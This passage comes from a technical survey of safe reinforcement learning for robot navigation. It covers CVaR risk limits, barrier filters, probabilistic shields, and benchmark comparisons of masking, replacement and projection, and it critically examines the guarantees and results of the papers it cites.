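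However, a limit on the CVaR of depth does not limit how often the robot enters. If the limit is 5 centimetres, the robot may intrude by 5 centimetres every time. Rare, deep intrusions can also have the same CVaR as frequent, shallow ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, intruding by 50 centimetres in 2 per cent of crossings gives the same CVaR as intruding by 10 centimetres in 10 per cent. A designer who wants to limit both frequency and depth needs a separate limit on $p$.

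The cost assigned outside the zone also matters. Akella and colleagues suggest using the negative distance to the nearest obstacle, which makes the cost of a miss negative. A CVaR of at most 0 then guarantees $p \le \varepsilon$, but near misses can offset intrusions. If half of the worst tenth of crossings intrude by 10 centimetres and the other half miss by 10 centimetres, the CVaR is exactly 0 even though the robot enters the zone in 5 per cent of crossings. If the cost is zero everywhere outside the zone, misses cannot offset intrusions, so a limit of 0 forbids entry.

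### WCSAC and the Gaussian assumption

An early way to train a neural network policy under such a limit came from Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*. Their algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses past experience and rewards the policy for some randomness. A critic is a network that predicts what will follow an action. WCSAC's safety critic predicts both the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the remaining discounted safety cost. If that cost is Gaussian, its CVaR is

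$$\mu + k(\varepsilon)\,\sigma, \qquad k(\varepsilon) = \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon))}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The factor $k$ is 0.80 for the worst half and 1.76 for the worst tenth. WCSAC applies the limit to this estimate through a Lagrange multiplier.

Yang, Simão and colleagues tested WCSAC in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In the simplest task, a robot had to reach a fixed goal near one fixed hazard. Each step in the hazard incurred a cost of 1, and the cost limit was 15. They ran 300 test episodes per method, over three random seeds.

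| Method | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no limit | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| SAC with a limit on the mean | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, worst half | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, worst tenth | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The method with a limit on the mean stayed within it, but its worst tenth of episodes spent more than twice as many steps in the hazard as the worst tenth without any limit. WCSAC met the limit for whichever fraction it was trained on, but earned a lower return. In the last row, the worst tenth contributes $0.1 \times 14.3 = 1.43$ to a mean of 1.4, so almost all the steps in the hazard come from those episodes. Roughly nine in ten episodes or more never touched the hazard, and the few that did spent at least 14 steps in it on average. This satisfies the limit of 15 steps, which does not forbid entry.

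The Gaussian assumption is a particularly poor fit for entries, because the cost is usually zero and occasionally large. For the entry indicator at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the Gaussian formula gives

$$p + 1.76\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

At $p = 0.1$ this estimate is 0.63, although the true CVaR is 1. At $p = 0.5$ it is 1.38, and at $p = 1$ it falls back to 1. A Gaussian critic would therefore rate a robot that always enters as safer than one that enters half the time. This is the flaw described earlier for adding a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, which is how the critic computes its estimate.

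Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, confirmed that the assumption of Gaussian costs can fail in training. In a toy game whose cost distribution had two peaks, the Gaussian version exceeded its limit on the worst tenth of outcomes, while a version that learned the cost quantiles directly, without assuming a shape, stayed within it.

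### How well tail limits work in navigation

Better estimates of the tail haven't solved the problem in harder tasks. Tetteh and Fleming first used three navigation tasks with many hazards to test five algorithms that limit the mean cost. The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. They then tried stricter methods, including critics that learn quantiles and penalise CVaR, on two of these tasks. None of the resulting policies met the CVaR limit. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130, against a budget of 25.

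Results were better for simulated running robots with a speed limit, where several methods kept tail cost within budget at a good return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this requires frequent episodes that are both safe and rewarding, which their navigation agents rarely produced. The stricter methods had only one training run per setting, so other settings might work. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also uses a CVaR limit, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main benchmark results include only mean cost, so those results can't settle the question.

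He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, had more success with a wheeled robot among eight obstacles. Their method, VIA, tracks the 90th percentile of the episode's cost and penalises predicted costs in the tail. In simulation, the robot collided in 1.7 per cent of episodes with VIA, 12 per cent with a version of WCSAC and 4 per cent with the best method that limits the mean cost. Widening VIA's tail from the worst tenth to the worst half raised collisions to 10 per cent, which suggests the focus on bad episodes helped. But with another CVaR method the robot collided in 24 per cent of episodes, more than the 15 per cent with no safety constraint.

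VIA's limit is also less strict than it sounds. The cost is 1 for each step within half a metre of an obstacle, the budget is 10, and a collision ends the episode. A robot could therefore collide after three such steps in every episode and stay within budget. VIA also adjusts its multiplier by comparing the budget with the mean cost plus the 90th percentile, rather than with CVaR. If 5 per cent of episodes have a cost of 100 and the rest have none, that sum is 5, which is within budget, while the CVaR of the worst tenth is 50.

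He and colleagues counted collisions on a real robot, which few of the other robot studies did. The robot collided in 8 per cent of 500 laboratory trials.

### DiffCVaR: a tail limit at every step

With a limit on the whole episode's cost, the policy must learn which actions are dangerous. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead applies CVaR to the barrier condition at each step. Its simulated robot drives through a 12 by 12 metre square among 20 moving obstacles that do not avoid it. The robot sets its speed and turning rate ten times a second.

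For each obstacle, the barrier $h$ is the squared distance between the centres minus the square of the combined radius. The usual condition in continuous time is

$$H = \dot h + \alpha_0 h \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha_0$ sets how fast the robot may approach. Since the obstacle's next movement is uncertain, $H$ is random. DiffCVaR requires the average of $H$ over its worst fraction $\beta$, here the lowest values, to be at least zero. If the movement is Gaussian, this becomes

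$$\mu_H - k(\beta)\,\sigma_H \ge 0,$$

with the same $k$ as in WCSAC. Suppose the obstacle's velocity towards the robot has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second. The filter then lowers the permitted closing speed by 0.16 metres per second at $\beta = 0.5$, by 0.35 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 0.53 at $\beta = 0.01$.

Each of these obstacles may continue forward or suddenly veer left or right, which a single Gaussian would describe badly. Wang and colleagues instead use a mixture of three Gaussians, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and apply the condition to each Gaussian separately. The robot must therefore allow for even an unlikely swerve to the left. Each condition is linear in the robot's control, so a standard solver can quickly find the permitted control closest to the one the policy proposed.

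DiffCVaR uses a neural network to choose the risk level, whereas an earlier method, *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025), adjusts it with a hand-designed rule. At every step, the network outputs a proposed control, along with a risk level and an extra radius for each nearby obstacle. The risk levels of the three nearest obstacles always add up to 0.5, so the network can only divide a fixed amount of risk among them. It can increase overall caution only by enlarging the radii.

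The training algorithm calculates how the filtered control changes with each of the network's three outputs. Suppose the policy proposes approaching an obstacle at 1 metre per second and the filter permits 0.7. A slightly faster proposal would leave the filtered speed at 0.7, so it would not affect the reward. But a lower risk level or a larger radius would reduce the permitted speed, and the algorithm can learn whether that increases the reward. The filter in CBF-RL was fixed, so the policy had no such settings to adjust and needed a separate barrier reward.

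Wang and colleagues tested each method on 500 episodes.

| Method | Success | Collision | Time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, no uncertainty | 57.0% | 43.0% | 6.6 s |
| CVaR filter, fixed risk level | 54.6% | 45.4% | 6.6 s |
| CVaR filter, hand-designed adaptation | 52.0% | 48.0% | 6.5 s |
| Reinforcement learning, no filter | 58.2% | 41.8% | 6.2 s |
| The same, CVaR filter added afterwards | 65.0% | 35.0% | 6.8 s |
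| BarrierNet, trained through a filter without uncertainty | 83.2% | 16.2% | 6.5 s |
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% | 6.9 s |

The improvement is large, but CVaR itself seems to explain little of it. Without learning, the CVaR filters did no better than the ordinary barrier filter. When Wang and colleagues trained DiffCVaR with the risk allocation and extra radius both fixed, the robot collided in 14.4 per cent of episodes, close to BarrierNet's 16.2. Learning only the risk allocation gave 14.0 per cent, learning only the radius gave 7.6, and learning both gave 2.6. Learning the risk allocation therefore appears to help mainly when the robot can also choose how much room to leave.

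The way the network encoded the crowd also affected the collision rate. A policy that used DiffCVaR's encoding of the obstacles and their recent movement, but no filter, collided in 19.6 per cent of episodes, less than half the rate of the ordinary learned policy in the table.

It is unclear how much DiffCVaR slows the robot. The main comparison gives it an average time of 6.9 seconds, but the comparison of its parts gives 14.4 seconds for the same policy, with identical success and collision rates. If the second figure is right, the robot takes more than twice as long as it does under the policy without a filter, which needed 6.4 seconds in that comparison. With 30 obstacles, DiffCVaR took 16.3 seconds and ordinary reinforcement learning took 5.9, but DiffCVaR collided in 7.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 57.6 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning.

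### From one step to a whole episode

At each step, the CVaR condition ensures that $H$ is negative with probability at most $\beta$. If the risk levels of all obstacles add up to at most $\beta$ at every step, Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of staying safe for $K$ steps is at least

$$(1-\beta)^K.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and an episode of 69 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is about $2 \times 10^{-21}$. The paper also gives a tighter bound that uses the Gaussian shape, but this guarantees a probability of only about two in ten million if the three obstacles share the risk equally. The experiments are therefore far better evidence about DiffCVaR's safety than the theorem is.

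The bound is so low partly because the proof counts every step that breaks the barrier condition as a failure, even though breaking it for one step rarely leads to a collision. A robot that approaches a little too fast from 2 metres away can still slow down at the next step.

A useful guarantee would need a much smaller $\beta$. To keep the probability of a collision below 5 per cent over 69 steps, the total risk per step would have to be about 0.0007. If that risk is split equally among three obstacles, the required margin rises from 1.5 to 3.7 standard deviations of $H$. This may be feasible in open space, but in a dense crowd there may be no control that satisfies all the conditions.

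When the conditions permit no control, the implementation relaxes them, and the theorem no longer applies. The filter also considers only the three nearest obstacles, while the theorem covers all of them. In the experiments, the simulator gave the filter the true parameters of the obstacles' random movements, which a real robot would have to estimate.

A robot can collide often even when nearly all of its steps are judged safe. He et al. checked states along their real robot's paths by calculating which actions the policy might take if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then simulating a sample of those actions for one control step. They judged 99.2 per cent of the states safe, yet the robot collided in 8 per cent of trials.

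## Shields: blocking dangerous actions in a finite model

A check that looks one control step ahead, like the one He and colleagues used, can miss later dangers. If a model has a finite number of states and actions, a computer can calculate the risk of each action through to the end of the task. A shield uses these risks to block or replace actions that are too dangerous.

### A shield for four states

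The designer first marks the bad states, which are those in the forbidden region. For every state $s$, the computer then finds $V(s)$, the lowest entry probability that any policy can achieve from there. In a bad state $V(s)$ is 1. Elsewhere

$$V(s) = \min_a Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

so $Q(s,a)$ is the entry probability if the robot takes action $a$ now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.

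Take a model of the factory floor with four states: the start, the edge of the restricted zone, the zone itself and the goal.

| State | Action | What can happen | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | detour | goal | 0 |
| Start | drive to the edge | edge | 0.02 |
| Edge | creep | zone 1%, goal 49%, still at the edge 50% | 0.02 |
| Edge | hurry | zone 10%, goal 90% | 0.10 |

Creeping is the safest action at the edge, so $V(\text{edge}) = 0.01 + 0.5\,V(\text{edge})$, which gives $V(\text{edge}) = 0.02$. At the start, $V$ is 0 because the robot can take the detour.

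In a larger model, the computer sets $V$ to zero outside the bad states and applies the formula repeatedly. At the edge this gives 0.01, 0.015, 0.0175 and so on. These numbers are all too low, so a computer that stops early understates the risk. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use versions of the calculation that also produce upper bounds, and build their shield on those bounds. The model only has to cover what matters for safety. Their shield for a Pacman game ignores the coins and tracks only the player and the ghost, but still needs more than 100,000 states.

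A classical shield blocks every action that could lead to the forbidden zone, however small the chance. At the start it allows only the detour, so the edge is off limits as well as the zone. This enforces the hard constraint if the model is right and $V$ is zero at the start. If noise makes $V$ positive everywhere, the shield would have to block every action, so it can only pick the least dangerous one.

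A probabilistic shield allows some risk. A shield with a threshold of 0.05 on $Q$ lets the robot drive to the edge and creep, but not hurry. The robot then enters the zone in at most 2 per cent of crossings.

### Small risks add up

A threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the risk over a whole episode. As with the barrier bounds, small risks accumulate, and a 1 per cent risk at each of 100 steps gives about a 63 per cent chance of entering the forbidden region. The calculation of $Q$ assumes that the agent will take the safest action at every later step, but the shield allows a risky action at the next step too.

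Two risky actions can each be within a risk limit but exceed it together. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent passes through three states in a row, and the last one leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. In each of the first two states, the agent may take an extra 10 per cent risk of entering the bad state. Taking one of these risks brings the total probability of entering it to 0.19, which is within a limit of 0.2, but taking both brings it to 0.271. Whether the agent can acceptably take the second risk depends on whether it took the first, and a threshold based only on the current state doesn't account for this.

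One remedy splits the permitted risk $\delta$ among the steps. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) compare each action's risk with a threshold for that step, with the thresholds summing to at most $\delta$. If the risk exceeds the threshold, a backup policy trained only for safety takes over. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 steps, an even split allows 0.0005 per step. This would block the drive to the edge, even though its risk of 0.02 is well below $\delta$. Goodall and Belardinelli call the even split overly conservative and suggest a running budget from which the shield deducts only each step's immediate risk.

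Their theorem states that the total entry probability is at most $\delta$, but as printed it omits the backup policy's initial risk. Suppose the first step has an unavoidable risk of 0.04 and the backup policy satisfies the limit of 0.05, as the theorem requires. If the robot then uses its full allowance of 0.0005 at each of the other 99 steps, its total probability of entering the forbidden region is about 0.086. The step thresholds should therefore add up to $\delta$ minus the backup policy's initial risk.

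### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues set out to find the best possible probabilistic shield. They define a shield as a function that takes the history so far and the agent's proposed choice, which may be random, and returns the choice to carry out. The function must be the same for every policy. They then ask for two properties:

- **Strong safety.** Whatever policy the agent uses, the shielded version has an entry probability of at most $\delta$.
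- **Strong permissiveness.** If a policy already meets the limit, the shield never changes its choices.

A classical shield has both when $\delta = 0$. A policy that never enters the region cannot take an action with positive $Q$ in any state it reaches, so the shield blocks none of its actions.

Heck and colleagues prove that, for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield with both properties. A tiny model is enough for the proof. Suppose the limit is $\delta = 0.5$ and a robot enters the factory floor through the left or the right door with equal probability. From either door, it can drive through the zone or go around it. Driving through only from the left door or only from the right door is safe, with $p = 0.5$ in each case, but driving through from both is unsafe, with $p = 1$.

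Suppose the robot stands at the left door and proposes to drive through. Its history doesn't show what it would have done at the right door. If the shield blocks the move, it interferes with the safe policy that drives through only from the left. If the shield allows the move, it has to block the same move at the right door, or it would leave the reckless policy unchanged. But then it interferes with the safe policy that drives through only from the right. The shield therefore can't have both properties.

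The argument extends to other limits if we add a step at the start. For $\delta = 0.05$, let this step lead into the zone with probability 0.025, to the two doors with probability 0.05, and otherwise straight to the goal. The total probability of entering the zone is then at most 0.05 exactly when the robot drives through the zone in at most half of the cases that reach the doors.

### What a shield can still guarantee

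Heck and colleagues construct one shield for each side of this conflict. Their optimistic shield adds up the extra risk along the observed path and allows a choice $d_t$ while

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} P_k\,\big(Q(s_k,d_k) - V(s_k)\big) \;\le\; \delta - V(s_0),$$

where $P_k$ is the probability of the path up to step $k$. It never interferes with a safe policy, because it counts every path not taken as if the robot had acted there as safely as possible. At the left door, driving through adds $0.5 \times (1 - 0) = 0.5$, which is just within the limit. The right door gives the same result, so the reckless robot gets through with $p = 1$.

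The pessimistic shield treats every path not taken as if the robot had acted as dangerously as possible there. It is always safe, but at the doors it blocks driving through on both sides, so the entry probability is 0, although the designer would have accepted 0.5.

Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, lie between these extremes. A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any further policy would make it unsafe. At the doors, one saturated shield allows driving through only from the left, another only from the right, and a third allows it with probability one half at each. The designer has to decide where to allow the risk. The proof that every model has a saturated shield relies on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't show how to find one.

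Heck and colleagues therefore work toward such a shield step by step, starting with one that allows only the safest actions. They go through a log of past choices and, for each one, calculate the highest entry probability of any policy the shield would allow if that choice were added. They add the choice only if this probability is at most $\delta$. The order of the log matters because accepting a risky choice with no benefit can leave too little of the allowed risk for a valuable choice later.

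The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode, it could let the robot drive through whichever door it started at, because it did not yet allow this at the other door. Every version of the shield would be safe, but the reckless robot would still enter in every episode.

The experiments cover a slippery corridor, a power management problem and two drone delivery tasks, the larger of which has about 87,000 states. The table gives the entry probability under each shield, followed by the share of choices that the shield allowed. The local threshold allows an action if its $Q$ exceeds $V$ by no more than a fixed amount.

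| Task and agent | Limit | No shield | Classical | Local threshold | Built from a log | Grown online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.050; 85% | 0.047; 84% |
| Small drone task, greedy | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% | 0.160; 54% |
| Small drone task, cautious | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0; 55% | 0.014; 100% | 0.011; 86% | 0.009; 81% |
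| Large drone task, greedy | 0.20 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.200; 74% | 0.197; 73% |

The local threshold tends to block either almost everything or almost nothing. It let the agent exceed the limit in two of these rows. It did better than the safe shields in the large drone task, but nothing guaranteed that in advance.

In practice, the theorem's guarantee restricts even the cautious drone agent. Its entry probability is 0.014, far below the limit of 0.2, yet the two new shields block 14 and 19 per cent of its choices because they have to stay safe for every policy, including ones this agent would never follow. The table doesn't show how much reward the agent loses, because it counts allowed choices and some choices are worth far more than others.

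Heck and colleagues also built shields that ignore the history. For the greedy agent in the small drone task, at a limit of 0.2, this version allowed 24 per cent of choices, while the shield with memory allowed 66 per cent. In power management, the version without memory sometimes allowed more choices than the one with memory, because once it permits a choice in a state, it permits that choice there after every history. Computing time was no obstacle, since even the online shield handled about 700 queries a second in its slowest test. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

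### Letting the agent divide the risk

The probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall works differently, because the agent must say more than which action it wants. It carries a risk budget $b$, which starts at $\delta$. With each action it also chooses the budget $b(s')$ that it will have in each possible next state, subject to two conditions:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s') \le b, \qquad b(s') \ge V(s').$$

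If the agent picks its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its actions, so the budget never rises on average. In a bad state $V$ is 1, so the budget must also be 1. The average budget is therefore at least the probability $p$ of having entered a bad state. The budget began at $\delta$, so $p$ cannot exceed $\delta$.

In their tests on several grids and the Pacman game, this shield kept the agent within its limit throughout training. The agent learned more slowly on grids where it had to find a safe way around lava on the direct route to the goal. The budgets also complicate the choice of actions. Goodall and Belardinelli compared this shield with their own simpler one on four tasks, giving both the true model. Agents using the simpler shield got higher returns on all four tasks, for example 26.3 versus 19.0 in one grid.

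*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget method to models whose transition probabilities are uncertain. They state that their shield is sound, meaning that it admits only safe policies, and optimal, meaning that it admits every safe policy. Heck and colleagues seem to have proved such a shield impossible.

Both results can be true because they concern different objects. At the two doors, a robot that plans to drive through only from the left assigns itself a budget of 1 at the left door and 0 at the right, which averages 0.5. A robot with the opposite plan reverses these budgets. Both plans pass, but the reckless robot fails because it would need a budget of 1 at each door. A shield as Heck and colleagues define it receives only the history and the current proposal, not these budgets, so at the left door it has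 to treat the reckless robot and the one that drives through only from the left alike.

The formal definition of optimality is also weaker than strong permissiveness. It requires that for every safe policy, some policy with budgets obeys the shield and earns at least as much, up to a small error, but it allows the shield to change an existing policy. To shield a finished policy that has no budgets, an engineer would have to add a rule for choosing them. If that rule used only the history and the proposed choice, the rule and the shield together would be a shield in Heck and colleagues' sense, and their theorem would apply.

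The implementation of the robust shield uses such a rule. To simplify training, it raises every next state's budget above its minimum by the same amount instead of letting the agent choose the budgets. At the doors, both budgets become 0.5, so the robot may drive through with probability at most 0.5 on each side. If driving through is valuable only from the left, the robot gets half the benefit it would get from choosing the budgets freely, and its entry probability is 0.25 instead of the permitted 0.5. The shield is still safe, but the optimality theorem, which assumes a free choice of budgets, does not cover this shortcut.

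### Learning the model from samples

All these calculations need the transition probabilities, which a designer rarely knows. The designer can estimate them by trying each action many times and using the observed frequencies, but this can miss rare dangers. If an action leads into the region once in 200 tries on average, there is about a 60 per cent chance that it never does so in 100 tries, and the shield will then treat it as harmless.

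Like Lu and Yi's certificate, the robust shield assumes the worst probabilities compatible with the samples, here within a range for each transition:

$$V(s) = \min_a \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s').$$

If every true probability lies within its range, a policy that is safe in the worst case is also safe in reality. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues set the ranges so that, with 95 per cent confidence, they all contain the true probabilities.

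To be confident in the whole model at once, the designer needs wide ranges for its transition probabilities. Suppose the model has 1,000 possible transitions and the designer divides an error probability of 5 per cent equally among them. If an action has never led into the region, its entry probability could still be as high as 0.65 after 10 tries, 0.011 after 1,000 and 0.0005 after 20,000. Over 20 such steps, the worst-case entry probability is 19 per cent with 1,000 tries per action and 1 per cent with 20,000. If the limit on entry probability is 0.05, the designer could not build a shield from 1,000 tries per action.

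If the possible transitions are known beforehand, the shield can rule out all others. Otherwise, no number of samples can prove that a transition never happens. In that case, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability, so enough tries would very likely have revealed it.

They tested the method on two versions each of a video buffering task, a grid with bombs and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, the robust shields were either impossible to build, as in a slippery version of Pacman, or so cautious that the agent earned little. With more samples, the ranges narrowed and the return rose close to what a shield built from the true model allows. Agents with shields built from plain frequencies often earned more at small and moderate sample sizes, but frequently broke the safety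 limit.

Each measured safety rate comes from only 15 episodes, over three random seeds. These are enough to show the large violations under plain frequencies, but not to confirm that a strict limit is met. Confidence in the robust shields therefore has to come from the theorem, which requires samples from the environment in which the agent will run.

Goodall and Belardinelli also prove a guarantee for a learned model, but it relies on an enormous number of samples. The number of visits to each state-action pair that they prove is enough grows with $(H/\varepsilon)^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and $\varepsilon$ is below the threshold for one step. For 100 steps and a threshold of 0.0005, this factor alone is more than 40 billion.

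### ProSh: a risk budget without a model

If the state is continuous, the agent can't learn a table of transitions. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) keeps the risk budget but replaces the model with a critic that predicts the lowest future safety cost after each action. A second network, the backup policy, proposes the action with the lowest predicted cost.

The shield in ProSh changes the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. If the predicted cost of the agent's proposal exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in the backup action until the average predicted cost is within the budget. Suppose the budget is 0.1, the proposal has a predicted cost of 0.3 and the backup action has one of 0.05. Leaving discounting aside, the shield uses the backup action with probability 0.8, because $0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. A classical shield would block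 the proposal outright, even if the best policy within the budget took an occasional risk.

The guarantee is only as good as the critic. If its error is at most $\Delta$ for every state and action, then the expected discounted cost satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le b_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c},$$

where $b_0$ is the initial budget and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the bound. If the cost is 1 for entering the region and the episode then ends, the cost can never exceed 1, so this bound excludes nothing. To keep the addition below 0.01, the error would have to stay below 0.00005 everywhere, including in states that the agent has hardly visited. Nobody can check this for a neural network without knowing the true costs.

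Even with a perfect critic, ProSh would limit only the expected discounted cost, not the probability of entering a forbidden region. The proof that it can reach the best return within that limit assumes a deterministic environment. In a random environment, the agent would need to divide its budget among the possible next states, which ProSh does by a fixed rule.

ProSh did well in six simulated robot tasks with three seeds each. It kept the average cost below the limit of 10 throughout training for two running robots with a speed limit, and after a few steps for two robots driving in circles. Two navigation tasks with hazards and a limit of 5 were harder. ProSh came closer to the limit than every other method that earned a substantial reward, but in both tasks its costs were not reliably within the limit, and CPO earned more reward.

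### Estimating the safety of longer manoeuvres

A shield without a model can also evaluate whole manoeuvres. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses among options, which are fixed behaviours that last several steps, such as driving right to the next intersection. Logical rules give the probability that a single step is safe, based on sensor readings from the neighbouring squares. An option's safety is the product of these probabilities over its steps, averaged over the ways the option can unfold. For example, an option with twenty steps that are each 99 per cent safe is 82 per cent safe.

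A critic learns this number from experience. After each step, it moves its estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by its estimate for the rest of the option. If the option has ended, the multiplier is 1. The estimate therefore covers risks that build up within an option, but not the danger of the state in which the option leaves the agent.

The shield multiplies the probability of each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to one, rather than blocking any option. If the agent is equally likely to choose an option with a safety of 0.99 and one with 0.01, the shield cuts the dangerous choice to 1 per cent. But if the agent would choose the dangerous option 99 per cent of the time without the shield, it still chooses it half the time with the shield. The method therefore puts no upper limit on how often the agent enters a forbidden region, even with a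 perfect critic.

Ascari and colleagues tested it in a simulated city. On the larger map, the agent had to avoid a military zone at all times and pedestrians near a school during school hours. With a critic that learned during training, the agent committed 87 per cent fewer violations than one that chose options without a shield, and 83 per cent fewer than one with a Lagrange multiplier. With a critic trained beforehand, violations were close to zero. Agents that chose single steps also committed few violations on this map, but never learned to reach the goal.

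The comparison with one-step shielding is fairer on a smaller map, where nearly all the agents learned to reach the goal. At each step the agent had a 30 per cent chance of repeating its previous action, so it could slide into pedestrians if it braked too late. Compared with the one-step shield, option shielding reduced violations by 75 per cent, and by 98 per cent with a critic trained beforehand. Options also help independently of the critic, since an agent that commits to a whole street makes fewer decisions that could go wrong. In both maps the designers supplied the options, the safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

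## What correcting actions costs in return: a benchmark comparison

A filter or shield that changes an agent's actions can lower its return for three reasons. Let $J_{\text{any}}$ be the mean return of the best policy overall, $J_{\text{safe}}$ that of the best policy that never enters the forbidden region, and $J_{\text{cert}}$ that of the best policy whose actions the filter accepts. If the agent earns $J_{\text{trained}}$ after training, its total loss is

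$$J_{\text{any}} - J_{\text{trained}} = \underbrace{J_{\text{any}} - J_{\text{safe}}}_{\text{obedience}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{safe}} - J_{\text{cert}}}_{\text{caution}} + \underbrace{J_{\text{cert}} - J_{\text{trained}}}_{\text{learning}}.$$

The reward lost to obedience is reward that only unsafe policies could earn. Reward is lost to caution because the filter's conservative bounds also reject some safe policies. Reward is lost to poor learning when correcting actions disturbs training, though this category also includes reward the agent would have missed anyway because of what it failed to learn.

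On the factory floor, the best route overall returns 10 and the best route that avoids the zone returns 9, so avoiding the zone lowers the return by 1. If the filter also rules out the crowded passage as a precaution, only the detour is left, and the return falls by another 1, to 8. If a robot trained with this filter hesitates and earns 7.5 on the detour, the remaining loss of 0.5 comes from imperfect learning.

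### Masking, replacement and projection

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues sorted 47 earlier studies by how their methods change an action, then tested the three resulting types on the same tasks. To see how the types differ, suppose a robot near the zone can drive at up to 3 metres per second in either direction but may approach the zone at no more than 1 metre per second.

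Masking lets the policy choose only from safe actions. If the actions form a list, the mask sets the probability of the unsafe ones to zero and rescales the rest. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues map the full range onto the safe range, but their formula needs both ranges to have the same centre. The robot's safe speeds run from 3 backwards to 1 forwards, so the mask has to limit them to 1 in each direction, and the robot can no longer back away quickly.

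Replacement swaps any unsafe action the policy proposes for a safe one, which can be chosen at random or by a fixed failsafe controller that, for example, brakes. Projection uses the safe action nearest to the proposed one. If the fastest safe approach is 1 metre per second, a proposed approach at 3 metres per second is reduced to 1. Barrier filters usually use projection.

### Results of the 2022 benchmark

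The two tasks were balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a simulated quadrotor at a fixed point while bounded random disturbances pushed it. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane. All three types of correction used the same verified safe set. From any state in this set, there is always an action that keeps the system inside it.

Krasowski and colleagues trained SAC, TD3, DQN and two versions of PPO, one with continuous actions and one with discrete actions. TD3 trains a deterministic policy against a critic, and DQN learns a value for each action on a list. They ran each configuration with ten seeds, training for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

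No corrected agent violated the constraints. Without correction, TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent in the final quadrotor tests, while discrete PPO had no violations.

The methods performed almost equally well on the pendulum. The table shows the average reward on the quadrotor, followed by the share of steps in which the filter changed the action. The printed reward formula gives values between 0 and 1, but the reported values are negative, so the code presumably subtracts 1, which would make 0 the best possible score.

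| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19; 12% | −0.25; 26% | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39; 23% | −0.31; 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13; 2% | −0.34; 46% | −0.25 |
| DQN | −0.05; 0% | −0.09; 12% | −0.15 |

Replacement averages −0.19 over these four algorithms, while projection and masking both average −0.25. With SAC, replacement also scored higher than projection (−0.15 against −0.20) and intervened in 5 per cent of steps, compared with 52 per cent for projection. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement did best on average. But masking did best with TD3 and projection did best with continuous PPO, and several of the gaps are smaller than the standard deviations.

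One explanation they offer is that random replacement spreads exploration evenly over the safe actions, while projection concentrates it at the edge of the safe range. Another is that a few projections in a row can leave the system with very few safe actions, and small numerical errors may then make the projection problem unsolvable. They also say that requiring a common centre hurt masking. *Excluding the Irrelevant* removes this requirement by allowing general convex sets of actions, so masking might do better today.

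The advantage also seems to come more from the random draw than from replacement itself. With TD3, SAC and both versions of PPO, replacement by the failsafe controller averaged −0.27, about the same as projection.

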